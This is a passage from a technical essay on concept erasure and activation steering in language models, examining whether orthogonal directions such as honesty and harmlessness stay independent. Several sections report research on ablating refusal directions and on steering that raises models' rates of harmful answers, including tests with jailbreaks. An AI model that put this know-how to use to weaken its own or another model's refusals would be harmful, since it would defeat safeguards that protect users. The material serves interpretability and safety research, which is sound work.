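INLP assumes that a probe for a concept uses that concept's features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even when the features for the concept and for the main task occupy separate entries of the activation and the concept's features are enough for a perfect probe.

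The problem arises because standard training tends to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. If the main task's features match the concept's label on those examples, a probe that gives the features some weight has a wider margin, even though its accuracy cannot improve. The probe's direction then shifts away from the concept's axis.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation represents gender and the second represents profession, with a positive second entry meaning "professor". A probe for gender learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Two professors of different genders have activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction moves the first to (0.6, −0.8) and the second to (−1.56, 2.08). A classifier that judges profession by the sign of the second entry would have called both of them professors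 before the projection, but would now call only the second one a professor because their genders differ.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the concept, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, froze it, and applied INLP to its activations. They varied how often the concept's label agreed with the main task's label, from 50 per cent (no correlation) upward.

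In one task, a classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". At every level of correlation above 50 per cent, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts to remove were gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. On an artificial dataset with 80 per cent agreement, the main task's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on the concept it was supposed to remove, so changing that concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

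The engineer's honesty direction could have the same fault. If honest examples in the training data also tend to be harmless, a probe for honesty may give some weight to harmlessness, even in a model that stores the two on separate axes.

### Erasers that protect a second concept

Researchers have since designed erasers that aim to preserve a chosen second concept. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, removes all covariance between the representations and one concept while leaving their covariance with another unchanged.

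In the example with a correlation of 0.6, SPLICE would turn the activation into (w − 0.6z)/0.64 times the vector (0.6, 1). The second entry keeps its original covariance of 1 with w, but its standard deviation is now 1.25, so its correlation with w is still 0.8. SPLICE amplifies the part of w that remains after erasure but doesn't recover the rest. Holstege and colleagues prove that an unregularized linear classifier retrained afterward makes the same predictions with SPLICE as with LEACE. The choice between them can matter when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model.

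They tested this by erasing gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models while trying to keep factual gender. For example, a plumber is stereotypically male, while a waitress is female by definition. They measured how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she". A multiplier of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original | Stereotype: LEACE | Stereotype: SPLICE | Factual gender: original | Factual gender: LEACE | Factual gender: SPLICE |
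|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype effect. LEACE also reduced the multiplier for factual gender by 19 to 60 per cent. SPLICE reduced it by 29 per cent in Llama 3 but raised it by more than half in the two Llama 2 models. That increase is a large change in something the researchers wanted to preserve, though it may be welcome for factual gender. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

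Some loss is unavoidable when two concepts are associated, as He and colleagues show with chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. An accurate diagnostic score is therefore higher on average for patients with tubes, but linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. An informative linear score can meet this requirement only if it differs between patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they have a tube, and this difference reveals something about the tube. The proof assumes only that two yes-or-no labels are associated, so it would also apply to associated labels for honesty and harmlessness.

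LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information survived in nonlinear form. In a second method, He and colleagues removed only the information about tubes that went beyond the diagnosis itself. The linear classifier's AUROC was then 0.865, which is 0.042 below its original value. After either method, the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of about 0.77, down from 0.87.

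The association here was unusually strong. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the part of LEACE's damage that comes from comparing people who differ in the erased attribute averaged only 0.011 to 0.014. Erasure can even help. When *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about which language Swiss court summaries were written in from their embeddings, searches for the same case in another language improved in every setting but one, where they were already perfect.

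*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that even after the best earlier erasure methods, nonlinear predictors could identify gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. The paper's method gradually reduces all statistical dependence on the concept, linear or not, and brought accuracy close to chance. Erasing gender from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model hardly affected predictions of profession when the method could use the profession labels, but those predictions worsened more with BERT and GPT-2. The loss of accuracy was also greater when the data tied the two concepts together more strongly.

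Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned more than a necessary link between the concepts. This is compatible with He's proof, which requires a shift between groups but sets no minimum loss of accuracy. Values may also be easier to separate in a more capable model, which would help engineers. In image generators, however, damage to related concepts can be severe. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that one method's preservation score was 31.96 for castles, which had a measured entanglement of 0.27, but only 1.81 for dogs, which had 0.89.

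### Making concept vectors orthogonal after training

Instead of changing the activations, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, changed the directions that represent the concepts. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often appear together, so separately fitted vectors for the two point in similar directions. The researchers fitted all the vectors at once and added a penalty for overlap:

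loss = detection loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's vector, so CCᵀ is their Gram matrix, which equals the identity matrix I when the vectors are all orthogonal and have length one. The weight α sets how much orthogonality matters. If α is too high, the vectors become orthogonal but no longer detect their concepts.

In two image classifiers, 300 rounds of training made the concept vectors almost perfectly orthogonal, while their AUROC for detecting the concepts stayed largely the same. Erogullari and colleagues also report that removing a concept with the new vectors affected correlated concepts less than removing it with the old ones.

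The image classifiers did not change, and readings along the new vectors can still be correlated, as z and w were on their orthogonal axes. If an engineer fits honesty and harmlessness vectors with this penalty, the angle between them will be close to 90 degrees because the training optimized for it.

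## How orthogonal directions interact in later layers

Later layers can mix the engineer's honesty and harmlessness directions even when the two are exactly at right angles in one layer. The isolation premise rules out this mixing for the two coordinates, and the readout premise rules it out for the behaviors that depend on them.

### The right angle that matters

Let B(h) be the model's honesty score as a function of the activation h in the steered layer, including the effects of all later layers, and let g be the gradient of B at h. A small step α along the harmlessness direction u changes honesty by about α(gᵀu). To first order, the step leaves honesty unchanged only if u is orthogonal to g, which orthogonality to the honesty direction v does not guarantee.

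For example, let v = (1, 0) be the honesty direction and u = (0, 1) the harmlessness direction, and let g = (1, −0.5) give the change in honesty per unit of steering along each axis. Although v and u are orthogonal, steering by 2 along u changes honesty by 2 × (−0.5) = −1. If harmlessness depends only on the second entry, steering along (0.5, 1) could raise it without reducing honesty, because that vector is orthogonal to g, though it is only 63 degrees from v.

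A model might read honesty with weights like (1, −0.5) because they can separate honest from dishonest texts better than (1, 0) does. Suppose the two groups of texts differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each group, both entries also vary for other reasons, such as topic, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The linear readout that best separates the groups is then proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting half of the second entry cancels some of the variation the two entries share. If a later layer uses this readout, raising the second entry lowers its honesty reading.

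Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering in three chat models. They built a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives something close to the best linear classifier, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

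For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering it. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for probing and steering. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, the best steering direction matched the best probe or lay further toward the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

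Orthogonality between two values' steering directions is therefore weak evidence that one value's steering direction is orthogonal to the other's readout. However, the experiment doesn't measure the readout gradient itself, because later layers may not necessarily extract truthfulness the way the best probe does.

Ong and colleagues came closer to measuring how directions interact in later layers. For each behavior, they trained a probe r on activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also used unsteered text to fit a linear map W that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. They then forecast the side effect of steering along a vector v as (Wv)ᵀr. For behaviors they had not yet steered, the forecasts had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.25 to 0.34 without W. The intervening layers seem to change which behaviors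 a vector affects, although a linear map captures only part of the pattern.

The first-order formula also explains how side effects can be asymmetric. The effect of harmlessness steering on honesty depends on honesty's gradient, while the reverse effect depends on harmlessness's gradient, so the two effects can even have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both results.

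### When two directions change each other's effects

Even a vector that is exactly orthogonal to the readout gradient can have side effects, because the gradient changes from one activation to the next. If the engineer steers by α along u and by β along v, the second-order approximation is

B(h + αu + βv) − B(h) ≈ α gᵀu + β gᵀv + ½α² uᵀHu + ½β² vᵀHv + αβ uᵀHv

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score. The last term is the mixed term, and it can be large even if u, v and g meet every test of orthogonality.

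Suppose the honesty score is x − 0.25xy, where x and y are the two entries of the activation. At (0, 0), the score's gradient is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to the harmlessness direction (0, 1).

| Steering from (0, 0) | Activation | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty by 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Harmlessness by 2 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Both by 2 | (2, 2) | 1 |

On a neutral prompt, steering toward harmlessness has no effect on honesty by itself, but it halves the effect of steering toward honesty. On a prompt where the model is already honest, at (4, 0), the gradient is (1, −1), and steering toward harmlessness by 2 lowers the honesty score from 4 to 2. An engineer who tested only neutral prompts would miss this drop.

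Some experiments suggest that interactions between directions are often small. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the joint effect of steering two features was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Ong and colleagues found that most behaviors changed nearly linearly with steering strength, at strengths low enough to keep the text coherent.

Curvature can still be very uneven. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured it for a loss based on how likely the model is to begin its answer with a word that signals the desired behavior. Their steering Hessian contains the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector:

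H_steer = α² E[JᵀSJ + Σ_j (∂ℓ/∂z_j) ∇²z_j]

Here z_j is the score (logit) of token j, J is the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the activation, and S is the curvature of the loss ℓ with respect to the scores. The first part would exist even if every later layer were linear, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear. The second part comes from the nonlinearity of the layers themselves. According to Azizi and colleagues, the first part usually dominates.

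The researchers estimated the curvature for four behaviors at three layers of three models, or 36 settings. Depending on the setting, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. The 15 most sharply curved directions contained only 1 to 5 per cent of the squared length of the usual difference-in-means vector. But steering along that part alone favored the opposite of the intended behavior on more than half of inputs in every setting. Removing that part turned the vector by at most 13 degrees, and the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 settings where the models wrote full answers.

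So a component that hardly affects an angle can noticeably affect behavior. But Azizi and colleagues measured each behavior's response to its own steering vector, so their results don't give the size of the mixed term for two values.

Halving the steering strength halves both the intended effect and any first-order side effect, so the ratio between them stays the same. Second-order effects fall to a quarter. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) applies the same kind of expansion to a model's loss when it predicts ordinary text. In its formula, the first-order term is zero if the model's predictions already match the text perfectly. For a model close to that ideal, damage to general prediction would grow roughly with the square of the steering strength, so reducing the strength would help more than it does with first-order side effects.

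### What normalization does to the other coordinates

Strictly speaking, the isolation premise already fails at the next normalization step. As *Angular Steering* (2025) explains, models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 apply RMSNorm before every attention block and block of neurons, so each block's input depends on the activation's direction but not its length.

This example sets the fixed length to one and ignores the learned scales. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.60, 0.80). Adding 3 to the first coordinate gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2 and becomes (0.83, 0.55). The second coordinate ends up almost a third smaller, even though the steering vector was at right angles to it.

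That example exaggerates the effect, because the steering vector is 60 per cent as long as the activation and points partly in the same direction. If a vector is orthogonal to the activation and ε times as long, normalization multiplies the coordinates it did not target by

1/√(1 + ε²)

With ε = 0.15, this is 0.989, so the other coordinates shrink by about 1 per cent. At the dose Raj used, a fifth of the activation's length, they shrink by 2 per cent. If the vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the activation, a dose of 15 per cent shrinks them by about 5 per cent. The shrinkage does not build up from block to block, because each block normalizes its own input while the residual stream keeps the original sum. Normalization alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large side effect, such as the 35-point loss of warmth that Ogasawara and colleagues measured.

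Normalization can have a larger effect on a vector's intended function. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors added at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighboring layers. When the researchers instead trained the layer-24 vector to act just after the next layer's input normalization, it performed as well as the layer-25 vector, so the normalization step had been limiting its effect.

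### Two orthogonal directions for refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues directly tested whether orthogonal directions stay isolated from each other when all the model's nonlinear steps are included. They started with the usual refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction that also controls refusal, constrained to be exactly orthogonal to the first. They ablated one direction throughout the model and tracked the cosine between the other direction and the activations at the last token of 128 harmful instructions.

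In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two orthogonal directions weakened the other in later layers, so orthogonality at one layer does not guarantee independence in later ones.

This result led them to the test of representational independence. Directions v and r pass it if, at every layer l in a chosen set,

cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l^(−v), r) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l^(−r), v)

where x_l is the normal activation and x_l^(−v) is the activation when v has been ablated. To find directions that meet this condition, they added a penalty to the training:

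loss = average over l of [cos(x_l, r) − cos(x_l^(−v), r)]² + [cos(x_l, v) − cos(x_l^(−r), v)]²

They applied the penalty only to the first 90 per cent of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much. With the penalty, the new direction and the usual one barely affected each other. They then found several more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones.

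Isolation can therefore hold approximately for some pairs of directions, and researchers can train for it. But all of these directions control refusal, so ablating one changes refusal even though the others stay as strong as before. The readout premise fails here even though isolation holds, so representational independence is not enough for behavioral independence.

The cosine also has a drawback as a measure, because ablating v shortens the activation and so raises its cosine with r even if the coordinate along r stays the same. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with v, the rise is about 5 per cent. Using the cosine is defensible, since later blocks read normalized activations, but two directions can fail the test without any change in their coordinates. The measurements were also taken at the last token of the prompt, so they don't cover the answer the model then writes. And because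 the experiments concerned only refusal, we don't know how easily one could find independent directions for two different values.

Another of their experiments does involve two values. They ablated the refusal direction and measured scores on TruthfulQA. They compared the usual direction with one they optimized by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless instructions.

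| Model | No ablation | Usual direction ablated | Optimized direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Ablating the usual direction lowered the truthfulness score by 3 to 8 points in every model, but changed scores on tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge by at most 2.6 points. Ablating the optimized direction instead made the drop in truthfulness 40 per cent smaller on average, with reductions ranging from 10 per cent in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. A good part of the spillover therefore came from the choice of direction, and the researchers reduced it by penalizing changes in the output rather than by adjusting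 the angle between directions.

### Rules, consequences and the order of steering

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied two concepts that are easier to separate in the data. Each question was about whether an action was acceptable and was framed in terms of either a rule or the action's consequences. Shi balanced the two framings against the correct verdict (permissive or prohibitive) and trained probes to find a framing direction and a verdict direction in three models.

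In every model, the correlation between the coordinates along the two directions was below 0.04 in absolute value. Shi therefore calls the directions orthogonal, but zero correlation means that their covariance-weighted cosine is zero, which doesn't imply that they are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. The balanced dataset also made a low correlation more likely.

Steering along the framing direction nevertheless changed the verdicts. On permissive questions that appealed to a rule, it raised the log-odds of "acceptable" in Qwen2.5 7B by 2.0, while steering equally strongly along the verdict direction raised them by 1.1. Another table in the paper gives −1.1 for what appears to be the same framing test, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. With either figure, the framing direction moved the model's verdict about as much as the verdict direction did, or more, even though the framing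 direction is almost uncorrelated with the correct verdict.

Shi's main evidence for independence is a test of whether order matters. Shi added one direction at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapped the layers and compared the outputs. The outputs differed by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. Shi reports that this gap is significant (p < 0.0001) and concludes that the two directions probably work through separate pathways.

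The result leans toward independence, but chance could easily produce it, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. About 8% of the random pairs depended less on order than the framing and verdict directions did, and the result was about 1.5 standard deviations below the random pairs' mean (SD = 0.134).

The test also cannot isolate interaction between the directions, because swapping them changes the layer at which each one acts, and that alone can change the outputs. At a single layer, the order could never matter, because adding two vectors gives the same sum either way. A cleaner test would add each direction alone and then both together, keeping each at its own layer, and check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

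Ablation gave no support for separate pathways. If each direction controlled its own part of the judgment, ablating it should affect that part more than the other, but Shi found almost no selective effect. Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy would change little. This is plausible, but it would mean that the two directions do not capture everything the model uses.

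### Activations that the model never produces

Interventions can also give misleading results when they create activations that the model would never produce by itself. Shi checked for this and found that 94.2 per cent of the entries of steered activations were within three standard deviations of their normal averages. That leaves roughly 200 of the 3,584 entries outside this range, compared with only about 10 if the entries followed a normal distribution.

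Checking entries one at a time can also miss unusual combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the center. The same problem arises for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

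Orthogonal directions let us change one coordinate without changing the other, but doing so can create unnatural activations. If honesty and harmlessness usually rise together in a model's activations, raising honesty alone can produce a combination that the later layers were not trained to handle.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including adding a difference in means. Some have no effect, because the next layer's weights cancel them. Others activate what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on all natural inputs. They illustrate hidden pathways with a small network in which three ReLU units read a four-entry activation, and any positive output means class A. Adding the difference in means between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), should change the output from class B to class A.

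| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second example: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B, first example: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second example: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B example after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

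Steering succeeds on both examples, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural example activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the vector had used the network's normal way of recognizing class A.

The hidden unit can also cause a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a context input. For the first class B example, the context value normally has to exceed 1.25 before the network chooses class C. Steering lowers this threshold to 0.75, so it changes the answer at a context value of 1 but not at 0.5. Similarly, steering toward honesty might leave harmlessness unchanged on every prompt in a test set but change it on others.

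Related problems appear when steering moves a language model's activations into the space between natural ones. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations in a straight line from one weekday to another. The model's predictions jumped between days that are not adjacent, and in some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any intended answer near the middle of the path. When they followed the curve of natural activations instead, the predictions moved through the days in order.

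Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In artificial tasks, the penalty also helped interventions learned on one set of classes work on another. They still have no reliable way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful, and they recommend testing interventions in varied contexts because nobody can test every context.

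## Whether angles predict the side effects of steering

Angles between steering vectors could be an easy way to predict side effects, even if a right angle doesn't guarantee independence. To test this, researchers measure the angles between many pairs of vectors, steer each behavior in turn, and check whether behaviors whose vectors are closest to 90 degrees apart affect each other least.

### Seven behaviors in four models

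Raj tested seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up facts), accepting correction or shutdown, self-preservation, preferring short-term rewards, and cooperating with other AI systems. For each of the 42 ordered pairs, Raj steered one behavior and measured the other at seven depths in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The steering vectors were differences in means, all added at the same strength relative to the activations.

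For each model and depth, Raj calculated the rank correlation between the pairs' cosines and their transfer (Raj's term for a cross-effect). The averages were:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and transfer, with their signs | 0.290 | 0.0002 |
| Absolute cosine and absolute transfer | 0.042 | 0.598 |

The first row shows that the direction of a side effect is partly predictable. Steering with one vector tended to strengthen another vector's behavior if the two pointed in similar directions, and to weaken that behavior if they pointed in opposing directions. This is very unlikely to be due to chance. Raj recalculated the correlation for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the behavior labels and got a p-value of 1/5,040, the lowest this test can give. The correlation was also positive in each of the four models, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. But a correlation of 0.29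 is weak, since one ranking then accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other.

The engineer's inference depends on the second row. Skipping the harmlessness tests because the angle is 89 degrees assumes that when the cosine is near zero, the side effect is too, whatever their signs. In Raj's data, pairs with small cosines had side effects about as large as those of other pairs.

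The two rows are consistent. If cosine and transfer were jointly normal with mean zero and a correlation of 0.29, their absolute values would have a correlation of only about 0.07. The second result may therefore mostly reflect how weak the first is. Any relation between the angle and the size of the transfer is too weak for a small cosine to guarantee little transfer, though the second result doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

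The layer made a larger difference. Steering 42 per cent of the way through the models produced an average side effect of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other six depths. In three of the four models, steering also worked best near this depth, so side effects may peak there because the models respond more to any steering vector.

Most of these side effects are small, which leaves less variation for an angle to predict and makes noise more of a problem. The test covers only models with seven or eight billion parameters, one way of building vectors, and choices between two fixed answers. The last limit could matter a lot, because results changed when Raj had the models write full answers. Steering still changed sycophancy in the intended direction, but steering hallucination either up or down raised it, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the intended effect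 can change between formats, the side effects probably can too.

### Some behaviors change under almost any steering

Ong and colleagues scored full answers, and their table of 67 behaviors allows a larger test. They fitted a line predicting side effects from the cosine on all but one behavior, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each behavior. The ordinary cosine explained 6 per cent of the variance in side effects for Gemma 3 4B, 1 per cent for Gemma 3 12B and 19 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B.

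Whitening the activations before computing the cosines raised the figures for the two Gemma models to 22 and 23 per cent, but lowered the figure for Qwen. An engineer would therefore have to know which cosine suits the model. Ong and colleagues could tell only because they had already measured the side effects.

The size of a side effect depended more on which behavior was measured than on which was steered. The measured behavior explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size, and the steered behavior explained 5 to 15 per cent. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, most of the strongest side effects were changes in taking initiative or giving examples. If a behavior responds to many different vectors, the angle between its own vector and any one of them will do little to predict how much it changes.

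One of their controls used random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal to almost everything. These changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 points for a typical statistically significant side effect of a real steering vector. This is weak support for the engineer's view, because a random vector is also nearly orthogonal to whatever later layers use to produce behavior. Researchers choose steering vectors because the model responds to them, so a steering vector for honesty is far more likely to affect other behaviors than a random one, even if both are at 89 degrees to the harmlessness vector.

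Other kinds of geometry may be more useful. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered four models with individual sparse autoencoder features, 300 per model. Duan measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how many later features it disturbed, relative to its effect on the output. Statistics collected before steering predicted both measures better than how often or how strongly the feature was normally active. These statistics included how crowded the feature's neighborhood of directions was, which features tended to be active together, and how the feature directly affected next-token scores.

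The best predictor of disturbance differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia-70M. Choosing features predicted to have fewer side effects did reduce side effects on new text in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but the reduction was not statistically clear in Pythia. Crowding describes a feature's position relative to all the others, so it may predict the total disturbance from steering but not whether steering will affect harmlessness.

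### Spillover between safety, truthfulness and bias

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects on behaviors closer to the engineer's two values. Its 18 datasets cover refusal, bias, hallucination, sycophancy and other social behaviors, reasoning, truthfulness, and moral and political judgment. It tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three build a vector from a difference in means, and the other two use the direction in which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

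They steered toward five goals: less refusal, less explicit bias, less implicit bias, and less of each of two kinds of hallucination. One kind contradicts a text in the prompt, and the other makes claims with no support in the prompt or the training data. After each intervention they measured what had happened to everything else, which they summarize as

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²]

Here y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the targeted area. If one of ten such datasets changes by 30 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 9.5 points. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and removes the signs, so an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended loss of the same size.

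Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed most, whichever goal the researchers chose. Average entanglement for these areas was above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models, but below 2 for reasoning. The largest individual changes were much bigger:

- Scores on social behaviors fell by up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusal consistently made sycophancy worse, along with the tendency to prolong conversations unnecessarily.
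- Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26 per cent. The loss was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen.
- Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by anything from 25 per cent toward the right to 28 per cent toward the left, depending on the model.

Of these goals, reducing hallucination is the closest to making a model more honest. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to contradict the prompt less made it more willing to answer harmful requests, far more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgments. This happened even when the researchers applied the steering vector only to prompts whose activations resembled those of the intended cases.

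A side effect can also depend more on the steering vector than on the pair of values. In Llama, two methods both reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced contradictions of the prompt while the other increased them. A single angle between these two kinds of hallucination could not predict both results.

Some of the side effects depend on how strongly a researcher steers. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. For refusal and hallucination, dropping this rule made steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the vector only to relevant prompts reversed much of the increase, but this did not work well for bias because the prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions.

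Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may cause these side effects. They did not compare side effects with angles, so their results show how large spillovers can be, but not whether geometry could have predicted them. The kind of model may also matter. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) found that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning may concentrate activations in fewer directions and so entangle unrelated behaviors.

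### When overlap with refusal predicts harm

The best evidence for using angles to predict side effects concerns refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward nine behaviors such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. None of the nine is explicitly about refusing harmful requests. The researchers measured how often the steered models gave harmful answers to 100 requests, as written and with two simple jailbreaks.

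Steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behavior. The effect on safety could not be reliably predicted from the behavior's meaning. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them safer.

The cosine between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the side effects much better. Vectors that pointed away from refusal increased harmful answers, and vectors that pointed toward it reduced them. In the main test, which used one of the jailbreaks, the cosine explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between behaviors in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six. Each figure is based on only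 nine behaviors, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

Even small cosines predicted sizable side effects. In Qwen2.5 14B, the fitted line implies that adding a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.1 raises the rate of harmful answers by about 18 percentage points more than adding an orthogonal vector, with both at full strength.

Most of the side effect remained when Li and colleagues removed this overlap, so the overlap cannot be the whole cause. They subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, which made the angle between the two exactly 90 degrees. The average change in harmful answers, whether an increase or a decrease, fell by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. In the main test on Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

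To see how both findings can be true, split the steering vector v into its component along the refusal direction r (with length one) and the remainder, v⊥. If g is the readout gradient for refusal, the first-order effect is proportional to

gᵀv = (rᵀv)(gᵀr) + gᵀv⊥

The first term comes from the overlap that the cosine measures. The second is the effect of the rest of the vector on refusal, which remains even without the overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest could matter because refusal depends on more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and because later layers can recreate a refusal component from a vector that had none.

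The cosine could still predict the total well if the two terms tended to rise and fall together, so that vectors pointing away from the refusal direction also reduced refusal in other ways. Making those vectors orthogonal to r would remove the effect of their component along r, but not the other effects. Once every vector is orthogonal to r, the cosine is zero for all of them and can't distinguish the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

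### Removing a direction learned from behavior

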